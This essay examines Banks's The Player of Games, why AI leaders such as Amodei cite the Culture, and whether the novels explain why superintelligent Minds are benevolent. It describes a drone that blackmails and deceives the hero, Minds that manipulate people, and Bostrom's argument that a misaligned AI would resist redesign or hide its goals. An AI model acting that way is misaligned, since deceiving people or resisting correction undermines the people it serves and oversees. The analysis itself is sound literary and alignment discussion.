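# Iain M. Banks's The Player of Games and the Benevolent Minds of the Culture

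## The novel, the Culture and its Minds

*The Player of Games* is a 1988 science-fiction novel by the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks. Its main character, Jernau Morat Gurgeh, is a champion board-game player from the Culture, a rich and peaceful interstellar society. Minds, conscious machines far more intelligent than any human, run the Culture's starships and the artificial worlds where its people live. Agents of the Culture trick Gurgeh into entering a tournament that decides who rules a distant and brutal empire, and they use his success to bring the empire down. The book is the second in the Culture series, which consists of nine novels and a collection of stories published between 1987 and 2012. Heads of AI companies now cite the series as a picture of a good future with AI.

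Banks (1954–2013) studied English, philosophy and psychology at the University of Stirling and made his name with *The Wasp Factory* (1984), a violent mainstream novel that outraged part of the British press. He used the "M." on his science fiction and left it off most of his other work. According to Norman's doctoral thesis on the series, *The Culture of 'The Culture'*, Banks's publisher had asked for the distinction. Norman also dates the first draft of *The Player of Games* to 1979, several years before Banks published a novel.

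Each Culture book has its own plot and mostly new characters, so a reader can start anywhere. Reviewers disagree about whether *The Player of Games* is a good place to start. Skardal's review for the Fantasy Literature site, also titled *The Player of Games*, recommends the novel as an accessible introduction to the series. Nussbaum (2010), in *The Player of Games by Iain M. Banks*, considers it the best made of the Culture novels she had read. But she would not give it to a newcomer, because the other books are more doubtful about the Culture's habit of interfering with its neighbours.

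### The Culture

According to Banks's 1994 essay *A few notes on The Culture*, the Culture began about nine thousand years ago as a loose federation of ships and space habitats. Their inhabitants came from seven or eight humanoid species and wanted independence from the states and companies they had grown out of. The Culture did not originate on Earth, but in the novella "The State of the Art" one of its ships finds Earth in the 1970s, studies it and leaves.

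By the time of the novels, some thirty trillion people live in the Culture. Most live on Orbitals, artificial rings about three million kilometres across that spin to produce gravity and a cycle of day and night. The economy is post-scarcity, meaning that goods are so plentiful that nobody has to pay or work for them. Automatic factories make nearly everything, and Banks specifies that their machines are too simple to be conscious, so no thinking being has to do the drudgery. People work if they feel like it, as they might take up a hobby. They live for three and a half to four centuries, can switch off pain, and have glands that release mood-changing drugs on command.

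The Culture has no laws and relies on manners instead. The usual penalty for bad manners is no longer being invited to parties. A murderer is offered treatment and is followed for life by a "slap-drone", a machine assigned to prevent a second killing. Citizens decide shared questions by referendum, in which each human and each intelligent machine has one vote, and a supervising machine usually carries out the result.

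The most powerful of these machines are the Minds. Banks compares a ship's Mind to a brain and the rest of the ship to its body, and the ship needs no human crew. The largest vessels, General Systems Vehicles, are kilometres long and carry millions of passengers. The Hub at the centre of an Orbital houses a controlling AI, often a Mind, which runs transport, manufacturing, maintenance and communications for up to fifty billion people. Norman notes that this work takes up only a fraction of a Mind's capacity. Gualeni (2021), in *Fictional Games and Utopia*, an article on the games in science fiction, finds Minds closer to Greek gods than to calculating machines, because they have quirks and interests, disagree among themselves and are frequently wrong. Banks takes the existence of such machines for granted in the stories, and in the essay he gives some reasons for expecting them to be friendly.

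Drones are mobile, individual machines that count as citizens of the Culture. Banks puts their intelligence at roughly the human level, though Norman places them somewhere between humans and Minds. A few AIs turn out to have personality problems, and the Culture offers them a choice of redesign, a restricted role or a form of exile. Gurgeh's story depends on a drone that appears to have had such problems.

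Contact is the small part of the Culture that finds other civilisations, studies them and, when it thinks this wise, deals with them. Ordinary citizens seldom meet one of its ships. Special Circumstances, Contact's secret service, handles cases where the Culture wants to covertly change the course of another society. It employs Minds, drones and humans, and sometimes hires mercenaries from outside the Culture.

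### The game of Azad

The Empire of Azad lies in the Small Magellanic Cloud, a galaxy near our own. A Contact drone tells Gurgeh that empires are normally too wasteful to last into the age of space travel, and that this one has lasted because of the game it is named after. In the imperial language, "azad" means a machine or system, and can also refer to an animal or a plant. The empire's people have three sexes: male, female and apex. Apices hold nearly all the power and treat females as property, while males serve as soldiers and servants.

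A match opens with smaller games of cards and dice, in which the players build up their forces and commit to a strategy. The main play then moves through three boards, the Board of Origin, the Board of Form and the Board of Becoming. These are at least twenty metres to a side, and the players walk on them to move their pieces. Some pieces stand for armies or resources. Others are living, genetically engineered "biotechs" that can change during a match according to how a player uses them. Chance plays a part, and players may form alliances against a rival. The game can't be played from the book, because Banks supplies only the fragments of the rules that the story needs. *Making and Playing Azad at Loncon 3* reports this limitation from a project that built playable imitations for a science-fiction convention in 2014.

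Every six years or so, about 12,000 players enter the main tournament, and the winner becomes emperor. The others receive posts based on how well they did, and players who drop out of the main series can go on to further games that settle their careers. Anyone may enter in theory, but in practice the ruling families buy better teaching, and Gualeni points to a programme of sterilisation, deliberate starvation and deportation that the rulers use to hold down everyone else's intelligence. The draw is also rigged. The first round puts players into groups of ten, and a female competitor tells Gurgeh that the supposedly random system never places two females in the same group, so the other nine players can combine against the only female.

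Azadians believe that the game models life so completely that "whoever succeeds at the game succeeds in life", because both require the same qualities. A way of playing is therefore also a political position. A player who favours a certain economic policy or religious creed will play in its spirit, and when that player wins, the policy or creed gains ground in the government. The tournament decides less which person will rule than which faction of the ruling class will dominate. The belief makes the game sacred, but an enemy can also attack it. If a foreigner with two years' practice and foreign values can beat people who have trained all their lives, the rulers can no longer claim to have earned their places.

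### The story

Gurgeh lives on the Orbital Chiark, where he plays games and lectures on them, but he is bored. He complains to Chamlis, an old drone friend, that a game people once played for money loses much of its pleasure in a society without money. Chamlis answers that those players could lose their houses and end up shooting themselves, and suggests that Gurgeh really wants to be a gambler. Around this time Contact asks whether he would go on a long journey, but he hesitates.

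Another acquaintance, the drone Mawhrin-Skel, has a grievance. It claims that it was designed for Special Circumstances, with military sensors and weapons, but that the service threw it out because its personality had developed badly. When a gifted young player gives Gurgeh an unexpectedly hard match, Mawhrin-Skel offers to help him cheat to get a perfect win, which nobody in the Culture has achieved in that game. Gurgeh agrees but fails to get the perfect win. The drone has recorded his cheating and threatens to make it public unless he accepts Contact's offer and, in return, gets Mawhrin-Skel back into Special Circumstances. Gurgeh gives in and goes on the mission. Contact presents it as diplomacy and denies any hope that he will reach the final.

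Gurgeh spends the two-year voyage learning Azad from the Mind of his ship, the *Limiting Factor*, which advises him to sleep holding some of the biotech pieces so that he will come to understand them. On the imperial home planet, Eä, a different drone accompanies him, Flere-Imsaho, ostensibly a library machine that has come as translator and adviser.

Gurgeh survives the first round although his opponents collude against him, which the rules allow, and he keeps winning. The empire's officials respond with bribes, a smear campaign in the press, an attempt to trap him in a sexual scandal and more than one attempt on his life. Horová (2022), in *The State at Play*, the fullest scholarly account of the plot, identifies his match against a high-ranking judge as the point where he crosses a moral line. The two have made a physical wager, which Azad permits, that the loser will be castrated without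 anaesthetic. Gurgeh is close to losing and fairly calm about it.

Before play resumes, Flere-Imsaho takes him through the poor districts of the capital. He sees people dying in the gutters, a gang beating members of an ethnic minority while a crowd watches, and an overcrowded, understaffed hospital. Then the drone shows him the television channels that are restricted by rank. The milder ones carry pornography that breaks the empire's own racial laws, and the most exclusive show real torture and killing, with children and pregnant females among the victims. Gurgeh returns to the board with no further qualms about the forfeit, plays as he has never played before and beats the judge. It emerges only later that the Culture had planned the evening to keep him in the match.

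By now Gurgeh speaks and thinks only in Eächic, the imperial language, and no longer in Marain, which the Culture designed. Flere-Imsaho notices a new callousness in his play and attributes it partly to the language. Away from the board, Gurgeh joins in the cruel sports of the emperor's court. Nussbaum reads this part of the book as being about a man losing himself in a foreign culture.

The authorities cannot let the public see an alien doing so well. They let Gurgeh continue on condition that he helps them pretend he has lost, and he says in an interview that the game is too much for him. State television broadcasts invented matches. The real final takes place before a small audience on Echronedal, a planet with a single continent running around its equator, which a wall of fire circles without ever going out. During the last match, the flames reach the castle where the players meet.

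His opponent is the emperor, Nicosar, who plays as the empire rules, by force and conquest. Partway through, Gurgeh sees that he has always arranged his pieces like the Culture, as a peaceful net "without any obvious hierarchy or entrenched leadership". The match has become a war between the two societies, but to Gurgeh it is also something intimate and beautiful that he and Nicosar are making together. When he tries to tell Nicosar this, Nicosar is disgusted and accuses him of treating a battle "like some filthy dance". Nicosar also says that life is not fair, and Gurgeh answers that people can choose to try to make it fair.

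On the night before the last session, Flere-Imsaho secretly visits Nicosar and tells him that Gurgeh is playing for the Culture in earnest, and that if the emperor loses, the Culture will attack the empire and take it over. Gurgeh doesn't know about the visit. Horová reads it as an attempt to make Nicosar abandon the rules and so discredit the game himself, so that the Culture would not need to invade.

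Nicosar does abandon them when he faces defeat. He plays the cards that stand for fire while his men wreck the castle's fire defences and start a blaze closer in, and he orders his guards to kill everyone in the hall. Summaries of the book differ over what happens next. In Horová's, he attacks Gurgeh with a sword while the drone seems to be out of action, until it reveals its military powers and "neutralises" him. EBSCO's *The Culture Series by Iain Banks*, a short reference entry, states only that he tries to burn Gurgeh and dies. In another version, compatible with both, Nicosar fires a gun, the drone's protective field turns the shot back on him, and the drone later refuses to tell Gurgeh whether it meant the shot to hit. After the attack, the drone shields Gurgeh while the fire passes over the castle.

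Gurgeh wakes in the ruins. Flere-Imsaho explains that the Culture sent him to bring down the empire from inside, and tells him about the threat to Nicosar. The empire has lost its emperor and much of its elite, and it collapses. Back on Chiark, Gurgeh tells his friends that he asked the ship what the Culture did about the empire. The ship answered that nobody had needed to do anything, because it "fell apart all on its own".

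The novel opens with an unnamed narrator who promises, in the extract that The Bookseller reprints, "I'll tell you about me later." The last page reveals that the narrator is Flere-Imsaho, the drone that looked after Gurgeh on Eä, and that it was also Mawhrin-Skel, the drone that blackmailed him on Chiark. It had been working for Special Circumstances throughout, and its disgrace was a cover story, though Gurgeh never finds out. The drone admits that it made up whatever it could not have witnessed, including Gurgeh's thoughts, but insists that the story is true and asks, "Would I lie to you?" Norman takes the question seriously and suggests another reading, in which Mawhrin-Skel really was an outcast and used Gurgeh to get back into the service under a new name. EBSCO follows the simpler version, in which the drone was an agent from the start.

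The schemer the reader meets is a drone, a humbler machine than a Mind. It blackmails Gurgeh, takes him through the slums and delivers the threat to Nicosar. The ship's Mind is the only one with a large part in the story, and its job for most of the book is to teach Gurgeh a board game. The Minds who planned the operation almost never appear. Chamlis, who once worked with Special Circumstances, warns Gurgeh early on that they are "tricky" and "devious", and gamblers who are used to winning, but no scene shows them choosing him or weighing what might happen to the empire's people. Gurgeh learns about their intentions only from the drone, after the emperor is dead.

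## Why AI developers cite the Culture as a good future

Among the heads of AI companies, Dario Amodei has drawn on *The Player of Games* the most. He is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and in October 2024 he ended a long essay on the benefits of AI with a reading of Gurgeh's match against the emperor. Other technology leaders have mostly praised Banks in a sentence or two, recommended one of his novels or borrowed a name from his books.

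### Public praise for the books

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, tweeted in April 2018 that "Banks' Culture series is brilliant". In a 2023 interview on The Ezra Klein Show, *A.I. Could Solve Some of Humanity’s Hardest Problems*, he recommended *Consider Phlebas*, the first Culture novel. Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, quote him as calling the series "the best picture of a post-AGI future". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work. They add that he especially admires *The Player of Games*, but the show's own list of recommendations has only *Consider Phlebas*.

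More recently, Hassabis has discussed the same themes without mentioning Banks. *Top Google exec says AI will rival humans in just 5 years* (Burleigh, 2025) quotes him predicting "an era of maximum human flourishing" in which people travel to the stars. In a July 2026 post reproduced by Reece (2026), he asked what economic models would help everyone thrive in a post-scarcity world, what values people would want to live by and where they would find purpose. Banks's novels offer answers to all these questions, which Hassabis still treated as open.

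Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, described himself in June 2018 as "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks". In December 2019 he advised reading *The Player of Games* and *Surface Detail* before *Excession*, another Culture novel. His family office, which manages his money, is called Excession.

SpaceX lands rocket boosters at sea on uncrewed platforms called drone ships. According to Metavert's *Iain Banks*, Musk named two of them after Culture vessels, *Just Read the Instructions* and *Of Course I Still Love You*. Boucher and McAvan mistakenly write that his "two rockets" have the names of ships in *Excession*. The names belong to the platforms, and both come from *The Player of Games*. After finishing Amodei's essay, the reviewer in EDRM's *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’* (2024) reread the novel and recognized two of its ship names.

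Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook (now Meta) chose *The Player of Games* in 2015 for A Year of Books, his public reading project. Jeff Bezos called Banks "a huge personal favourite" when Amazon was planning a television series about the Culture, which it cancelled in 2020. Boucher and McAvan also count Sam Altman of OpenAI among the declared admirers, but their evidence is that commentators have compared OpenAI's plans with the Culture. There is evidence that most of these men like the books, but little about what they take from them.

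### Why a goal needs a picture

At the start of his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei writes that he usually talks about the risks of AI because the benefits will largely arrive by themselves, while the risks may not go away unless people act. But he thinks fear isn't enough to make people cooperate. They also need "a genuinely inspiring vision of the future", an outcome that leaves everyone better off and is worth some sacrifice.

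Fiction describes many machine catastrophes and far fewer good outcomes in any detail. The Culture novels describe people who live for centuries, fall out with their friends, give lectures and get bored, alongside machines that can outthink them. In *Why the Culture Wins*, the philosopher Joseph Heath argues that Banks also thought more carefully than most writers about how technology changes society. Banks asks how an invention would change the institutions around it, whereas Frank Herbert's *Dune* gives a galactic civilisation an emperor and feuding noble houses, and Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* series replays the fall of Rome. Heath points out that a society with slap-drones no longer needs a criminal justice system, so the state loses one of its main jobs.

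This level of detail lets readers test Amodei's hopes against a specific life. He expects that people will still find meaning when AI does everything better, because most people are not the best in the world at anything and don't much mind. He sometimes spends a day trying to get better at a video game, and he suggests that in a world after AI, people could devote years to a very difficult task "with a complex strategy". Gurgeh lives this way on Chiark, with fame and friends as well, and at the start of the novel he is bored. He regains his enthusiasm only in a tournament where people can lose their careers and their bodies. Heath thinks the problem is general. He argues that hobbies are fun but can't give a life meaning, because nothing would change if you stopped. The opening of the novel Amodei recommends casts doubt on this part of his vision, but it doesn't refute him, because he puts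 more weight on relationships than on achievement.

He is wary of science fiction, and has written little about AI's benefits partly because he thinks a "sci-fi" tone brings in unstated assumptions about what kind of future is desirable. He admits in a footnote that citing Banks breaks his own rule, but defends it by calling science fiction "one of our only sources of expansive thought experiments about the future". His warning applies to the Culture too, since anyone who adopts it as a goal also adopts Banks's assumptions about who is in charge.

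### Amodei's argument from the game

Most of the essay describes what AI might achieve within five to ten years in health, mental health, poverty, government and work. Amodei finds this vision radical, yet it feels obvious to him, as if many separate attempts to imagine a good world would lead to roughly the same one. He uses *The Player of Games* to explain why this might be so.

In Amodei's telling, Gurgeh comes from a society with principles much like those in his essay. Gurgeh plays a game that a repressive, militaristic empire designed around ruthless competition, and the game is complex enough for a player's strategy to reflect his political and philosophical outlook. Gurgeh defeats the emperor, and Amodei concludes that the Culture's values are "a winning strategy" even in a game their opponents designed. He cites a post by the blogger Scott Alexander with the same thesis, that competition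 defeats itself and gives way to compassion and cooperation.

Amodei then gives a reason that doesn't depend on the plot. He thinks the Culture's values win because they are "the sum of a million small decisions" that each have moral force and tend to bring people onto the same side. It is easy to argue that children shouldn't die of a preventable disease, then that everyone's children have an equal right to be saved, and then that people should work together to save them. Similarly, most people agree that someone who attacks others without need should be punished, and from there it is easy to argue that punishments should be consistent for everyone. Intuitions about fairness, cooperation, curiosity and autonomy build on one another in a way that destructive impulses often don't, and they lead to the rule of law, democracy and Enlightenment values if people follow them far enough. Amodei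 calls this "a statistical tendency" and doesn't claim it is inevitable. He sees AI's role as helping people get there sooner.

The Minds do not appear in this passage. Amodei endorses the Culture's values, including people's autonomy over their own lives, but the future he wants is democratic, which is quite different from government by machines. Elsewhere in the essay he suggests that AI could assist judges but says he is not proposing that it replace them. He comes closest to describing something like the Minds when he speculates about the distant economy. One possibility he lists is that AI systems would run it and distribute resources to people, using judgments that ultimately derive from human values. He says this and the other arrangements he mentions all have "tons of possible problems".

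In "Machina Deus", an essay on his blog Continuations, Albert Wenger doubts that the values can be separated from the Minds so easily. He writes that someone who hasn't read the Culture novels could think Amodei's ending is simply about values, but that "benevolent machine gods" rule in the books. Amodei took his title from the poem "All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace", and he refers to "transcendent beauty" in his last lines. Wenger interprets all this as a longing to submit to gods, and warns that once called, they "may be impossible to get rid of".

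A title and a turn of phrase are weak evidence of what someone longs for. Amodei's proposals leave elected governments in charge, and in his opening pages he complains about AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation. But Wenger has noticed a real gap. The Culture can do without money, police and compulsory work because the Minds and simpler machines do what those institutions do elsewhere. Someone who wants the Culture's values without the Minds has to explain who or what will do that work.

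### How far the story supports him

On the board, the novel bears Amodei out. Gurgeh's peaceful net is about to beat Nicosar's play by conquest when Nicosar wrecks the match.

The games before the final are less flattering to the Culture. Gurgeh's play grows callous, and he beats the judge only after the Culture arranges an evening that removes his scruples. He wins these games partly by becoming more like his opponents. He also has exceptional talent, a lifetime of practice and two years' coaching from a Mind, so even if he had won without growing callous, that would not show that he won because of his values.

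Amodei's mechanism depends on other people coming over to the better side, which hardly happens in the book. Gurgeh's talk of shared beauty disgusts Nicosar, and the empire's public never sees the final. The clearest change of outlook is Gurgeh's, and it is towards Azad. The empire falls after a secret threat to the emperor and a deadly fire. Because Banks decided who would win, his novel can illustrate the claim that decent values prevail but can't count as evidence for it.

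The section of Amodei's essay on peace and government resembles the novel's plot more closely than the essay's ending does. In that section, he sees "no strong reason" to believe that AI will naturally favour democracy and peace, and he calls the triumph of liberal democracy "perhaps not even likely". He proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure the supply of advanced chips, keep them from its adversaries and use AI to gain military superiority. He calls that superiority the stick, and the carrot would be a share in AI's benefits for countries that support the coalition's efforts to promote democracy. Over time, even the worst adversaries would be better off accepting this bargain than fighting "a superior foe".

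This is an open policy for elected governments, whereas Special Circumstances works by deceit. But in both cases a society with attractive values also relies on overwhelming power and makes sure its rival knows about it. A more accurate lesson from Gurgeh's mission might be that good values won with a great deal of help. Amodei has since put more stress on the danger. His January 2026 follow-up essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, recalls a different work of science fiction, in which a woman wants to ask aliens how they survived their "technological adolescence" without destroying themselves. He writes that it is "deeply unclear" whether human institutions are mature enough for the power they are about to receive.

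### Heath's rival explanation

Heath agrees that the Culture wins, but he attributes this to how well it spreads. He starts from Richard Dawkins's idea of the meme, a unit of culture that is copied from person to person much as a gene is copied from parent to child. Some memes, like cooking with fire, spread because they are useful. Others, like chain letters, don't help the people who carry them and spread only because they are good at being copied.

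Heath argues that for most of history, cultures succeeded by supporting effective institutions. People imitated Rome because Roman culture sustained a large and lasting empire. Today nearly every country has settled on a market economy and a bureaucratic state, so cultures differ less in how well they work. Banks imagines the end of this trend, where machines have solved the practical problems, cultures no longer have to be useful, and the one that best suits humanoid tastes spreads furthest. Horza, the hero of *Consider Phlebas*, fights against the Culture because he finds its appeal shallow, a matter of parties, sex and drug glands.

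Contact spreads the Culture through agents who see themselves as helping the right side win on other worlds, though seen from outside, they turn each society they meet into another copy of the Culture. This work also keeps the Culture going, because it gives people with no needs a reason to feel useful. Heath compares the Culture with the Borg, the machine collective in *Star Trek* that forcibly absorbs other species. He suggests that Banks's trick is to get the reader to sympathise with the Borg, and he finds this "most obvious in The Player of Games".

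Heath's reasoning allows a bad culture that spreads easily to win, while Amodei's gives grounds to expect it to lose. *The Player of Games* can't settle the matter, because the Azadians don't adopt the Culture's way of life during the story. Heath explains their collapse separately, using the empire as his extreme example of a society whose institutions and culture depend on each other, so that both collapse when the emperor loses at the game. On that explanation, the empire falls because it is brittle, which is little evidence of how good the Culture is.

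One reader pointed out a weakness in the Borg comparison in the comments under Heath's essay. It would fit any society, including the Culture's enemies, because every society tries to pass itself on. Heath also doesn't rule out that a way of life might spread because it is good for people. Long life and freedom from drudgery are attractive for reasons Amodei would happily defend.

### The charge of misreading

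Many critics think the admirers have misunderstood Banks. Literary Hub's *Elon Musk Just Doesn’t Understand the Sci-Fi Visions of Iain M. Banks* (2025) makes this criticism of Musk, and Díez (2026) extends it to technology magnates in general in *La ciencia ficción que leyeron (y malinterpretaron) los tecnoligarcas*, a Spanish magazine feature. Boucher and McAvan, literary scholars at Deakin University in Australia, argue this most fully.

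Banks was a socialist who disliked the very rich, and Boucher and McAvan read his novels as deliberately two-sided. The Culture is tolerant and equal, but machines manage it, and it behaves like an imperial power when it meets people it disapproves of. Irony connects the two sides, and a reader who misses it finds only a blueprint for utopia and an exciting story about secret agents. Boucher and McAvan think the books give executives a ready-made and respectable way to justify what they are already doing, but do not claim that executives are trying to make the novels come true.

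Special Circumstances, which breaks the Culture's rules to protect the Culture, matters most to this argument. Boucher and McAvan connect it with the "state of exception" of the German jurist Carl Schmitt, in which a ruler suspends the law to meet an emergency. They argue that AI companies also offer a future in which disruption comes first, with white-collar unemployment projected at 30–40%, and abundance comes later. A reader who has accepted that good people may do harm now for a great benefit later will find the disruption easier to excuse. They add that some thinkers popular in the industry count so many possible future minds that the ten billion people expected on Earth by mid-century hardly matter by comparison.

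Their account of Amodei weakens the case. They say he thinks the Culture's values win because AI cuts short competition and violence, but he argues that moral intuitions accumulate and draw people together, and that AI only speeds this up. They also report him as saying that the Culture exemplifies "principles laid out here", when he wrote, more loosely, "principles not unlike those I've laid out here". They make a slip in summarizing the novel too. They write that the emperor's Grand Marshal fires the fatal shot, whereas in other accounts the emperor, Nicosar, attacks Gurgeh himself.

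The admirers can also reply that finding the Culture attractive is not a misreading. Boucher and McAvan acknowledge Banks's "clear preference for the society of abundance and its benevolent machines", and they conclude that the novels' faith in AI is partly to blame for how easily they are borrowed. In the statements quoted here, Amodei, Hassabis, Musk and Zuckerberg never hold up Special Circumstances as a model. Boucher and McAvan infer largely from the name of Musk's family office that he sees himself as a superior intellect beyond ordinary morality. Amodei hopes for cures and incomes for people alive in the next decade, and he writes that it is dangerous to see companies as "unilaterally shaping the world".

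The Culture's admirers have a weaker answer on ownership. Nobody in the Culture owns a Mind or pays for what the factories make, while private companies build today's AI and sell access to it. Amodei expects the present economic system to stop making sense eventually, and suspects its replacement is something "no one today has done a good job of envisioning".

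## Whether the novels explain why the Minds are good

A Mind that runs a starship controls every system on board, including life support, and no passenger could overpower it. It looks after its passengers anyway, and the Culture's appeal depends on this. Critics object that Banks simply assumes the Minds are good. If so, his novels can describe life among friendly superintelligences but give no reason to expect that real ones would be friendly.

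According to *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* in The New Atlantis, the series has no equivalent of HAL 9000, the computer that murders astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and no Mind ever harms a person. The second claim is too generous to the Minds of *Excession*, some of whom help to start a war, but it reflects how much Banks takes the Minds' good conduct for granted in most of the books.

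Banks gives reasons for expecting conscious machines to be friendly, mostly in a few paragraphs of his 1994 essay. He is cautious about them, conceding that real AIs might refuse to have anything to do with their makers and calling it only "quite possible" that they would agree to help.

### Intelligence and goals

We could expect the Minds to be good if sufficient intelligence guaranteed goodness. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, lists this view, "Superintelligence is Benevolence", among common objections to worrying about AI. The standard answer is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake.

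Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. A machine could use that skill to cure diseases or to count the grains of sand on a beach, and getting better at planning would not make it stop counting. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind might be unable to hold complicated goals, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

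A brilliant machine might recognize that cruelty is wrong and still be cruel, if David Hume was right that such a belief can't move anyone to act without a desire to go with it. Bostrom's thesis doesn't require Hume to be right. Even if some moral truths motivate everyone who fully understands them, a machine might plan superbly and still lack whatever it takes to understand them.

The thesis allows for good superintelligences. Bostrom accepts that designers might build one that values human welfare, though he suspects it would be easier to build one that only wants to calculate the digits of pi. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes the practical point that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will care about people or be averse to power. So Banks can explain the Minds' goodness by their design but not by their intelligence, and he then needs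 to say how the designers made them good.

### Banks's reasons

For nearly all of the Culture's history, other AIs have designed its AIs, within what Banks calls "very broad parameters". The machines must want to live, to have experiences and to understand things, and they must find existence and their own thinking rewarding. These requirements don't include kindness. A machine could meet all of them and be indifferent to people, and its wish to live might even make it dangerous to anyone who could switch it off. Good designers may well produce good successors, but that doesn't explain how anyone made the first good designer.

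Banks also thinks conscious machines might choose to help the civilisation that made them. The Culture's AIs appeared at about the time its people moved into space, and the two worked together to survive there. He believes living in the vacuum of space makes people aware of how much they depend on one another. He adds that conscious beings hate to feel exploited or useless, and that the Culture avoids making its machines feel either way.

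This would remove some motives for revolt, but the machine counting sand has no grievance. Mutual dependence also doesn't explain why the machines kept cooperating after survival in space became routine and they no longer needed the humans. Banks says the civilisation's aims became moral instead of material, which describes the Minds' good behaviour without explaining it.

Banks develops the argument from boredom furthest. Someone could build a von Neumann machine, a device that copies itself, and let the copies multiply until the universe contains nothing else. He asks, "where is the fun in that?" He argues that interest comes from turning the unknown into the known, so a uniform universe with nothing left to learn would repel "any self-respecting AI". He suspects that only humans find such machines frightening, because we half-recognise the obsessiveness, and that an AI would find the idea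 mad and, worst of all, boring.

The argument works only for a machine that already values novelty. Bostrom lists scientific curiosity first among the traits that people associate with wisdom but shouldn't assume a superintelligence will have. A superintelligence would want information that helped it reach its goal, but it might not value understanding for its own sake. If its goal were to make as many paperclips as possible, it would not get bored of making them. Banks partly concedes this in his list of parameters, since the Culture has to design its machines to want to understand.

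Bostrom also gives reasons why an AI would spread at all. Matter and energy are useful for almost any goal, and launching one successful self-copying probe could give an AI access to a large part of the observable universe. An AI that cared only about its home planet could still use distant resources to defend it. One that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might keep gathering resources to check its count again and again.

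Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same means. This idea is more contested than the orthogonality thesis might suggest. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that none of the leading defences, including mathematical theorems about power-seeking, establishes a version strong enough to support the fear that power-seeking AI threatens humanity's existence. If so, a superintelligence might well stay at home, though boredom with travel need not be the reason.

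Curiosity alone would not make a machine safe, because it might find wars and epidemics fascinating. Fetlińska (2018), in *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series*, treats the Minds' taste for intrigue and their interest in getting people to do things for the fun of it as part of their playfulness.

Banks has a better argument about self-copying machines. They sometimes break out in his galaxy, probably by accident, but something so "rampantly monomaniac" doesn't last long against more rounded beings, who want only to alter its software a little and make friends. This argument doesn't depend on what the machines find interesting. It is also consistent with Bostrom's prediction of unlimited expansion, which is about a superintelligence with no serious rivals. Bostrom says that competition complicates matters in ways nobody fully understands. But Banks's remedy requires powerful,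 friendly civilisations to exist already, so it wouldn't help a planet that builds its first superintelligence alone.

Finally, Banks admits that the Culture sometimes makes a faulty AI, which is what Mawhrin-Skel pretended to be. The Culture offers such an AI redesign, a restricted role or exile, which is easier to imagine for a drone than for a Mind. Bostrom argues that an agent normally has reason to protect its final goals from change, since a future self with different goals would stop pursuing the present ones. A Mind that had come to want something terrible would therefore have reason to refuse the redesign, or to hide that it needed one. But Bostrom also allows that an agent might change its goals because others want it to, or so that they can trust it to keep a bargain. A Mind surrounded by thousands of equals might accept the Culture's offer for these reasons, if most of them were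 sound.

Each of these reasons assumes that good machines, or at least curious and cooperative ones, already exist. Banks knew he had left out how the Culture began. Near the end of the essay, he writes that its formation was "a lot less easy" and more troubled than its later manner might suggest. He calls this an untold story, too complicated to tell there.

Banks's remarks about the Culture's early days are mostly political. The Culture was most vulnerable while its founders were still struggling for independence. Banks thinks the rebels were bound to succeed eventually, because the forces of repression have to win every time and the rebels only once. With superintelligence, the same asymmetry could work against the builders, who might have to get every powerful machine right because a single bad one could ruin them.

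### Values inherited from the makers

Banks came closer to an explanation in *Look to Windward* (2000), in a passage that Fetlińska quotes and summarises. He writes that it would be foolish to build a mind that could outgrow your own and also loathed you. The Culture's AIs "reflect the civilisational demeanour of their source species" and always keep something of its character. Other civilisations tried to make AIs with none of their makers' morality or values. These "perfect AIs" Sublimed, or left the material universe for good, almost as soon as they existed.

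This agrees with Bostrom better than the argument from boredom does. In the novel, a machine without inherited values loses interest in everyone and leaves, rather than reasoning its way to kindness. But the passage explains only why people would want a friendly machine, not how to make one. The blank machines also all make the same harmless choice, which is convenient. If goals can vary as freely as Bostrom thinks, some of the machines should have stayed and used the planet for their own goals.

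Fetlińska suggests why inheritance might lead to affection. Minds have strong emotions, depend on a physical body, love language and tell stories, so they can sympathise with slower creatures who share these traits. One ship in *Excession* recalls its duty to get to know the people on board, and says that anyone in that position soon becomes fascinated by them.

That likeness is a thin safeguard, because people share emotions, bodies, language and stories with one another and still commit massacres.

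A species can also pass on to its machines only the traits it has, so a machine that took after us would inherit a more mixed set than the Minds did. Banks jokes that his humanoids seem to have no real greed, paranoia, stupidity, fanaticism or bigotry. He also warns that the Culture's fundamental rationality may rule out anything similar for human beings.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, is more hopeful about real systems. He argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to large language models because they learn values and knowledge together from human writing. Any plan has far too many possible steps and consequences for a computer to examine them all, so a planner needs a sense of what is relevant, and values supply much of it. If someone asked a language model to design a paperclip factory, he thinks there would be zero chance of it proposing human flesh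 as a raw material.

Even if Heylighen is right about chatbots, his argument doesn't carry over to the Minds. He is reassured partly because language models have no drive of their own to survive or compete, whereas the Culture designs its machines to want to live. He also accepts that forcing a model to maximise a single measure would encourage it to find harmful shortcuts, so his reassurance depends on how developers train a model as well as on the text they use.

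### Minds that drift and plot

In the novels, superintelligence doesn't guarantee goodness. Other civilisations have superintelligences that don't share the Culture's values. Some of the Culture's Minds become Eccentrics, who no longer fully share its outlook, and in rare cases one drifts so far that the Culture destroys it. In *Excession*, a ship called the *Grey Area* reads people's thoughts without permission, which the Culture considers the worst possible manners. The other Minds shun it and give it an obscene nickname but don't stop it.

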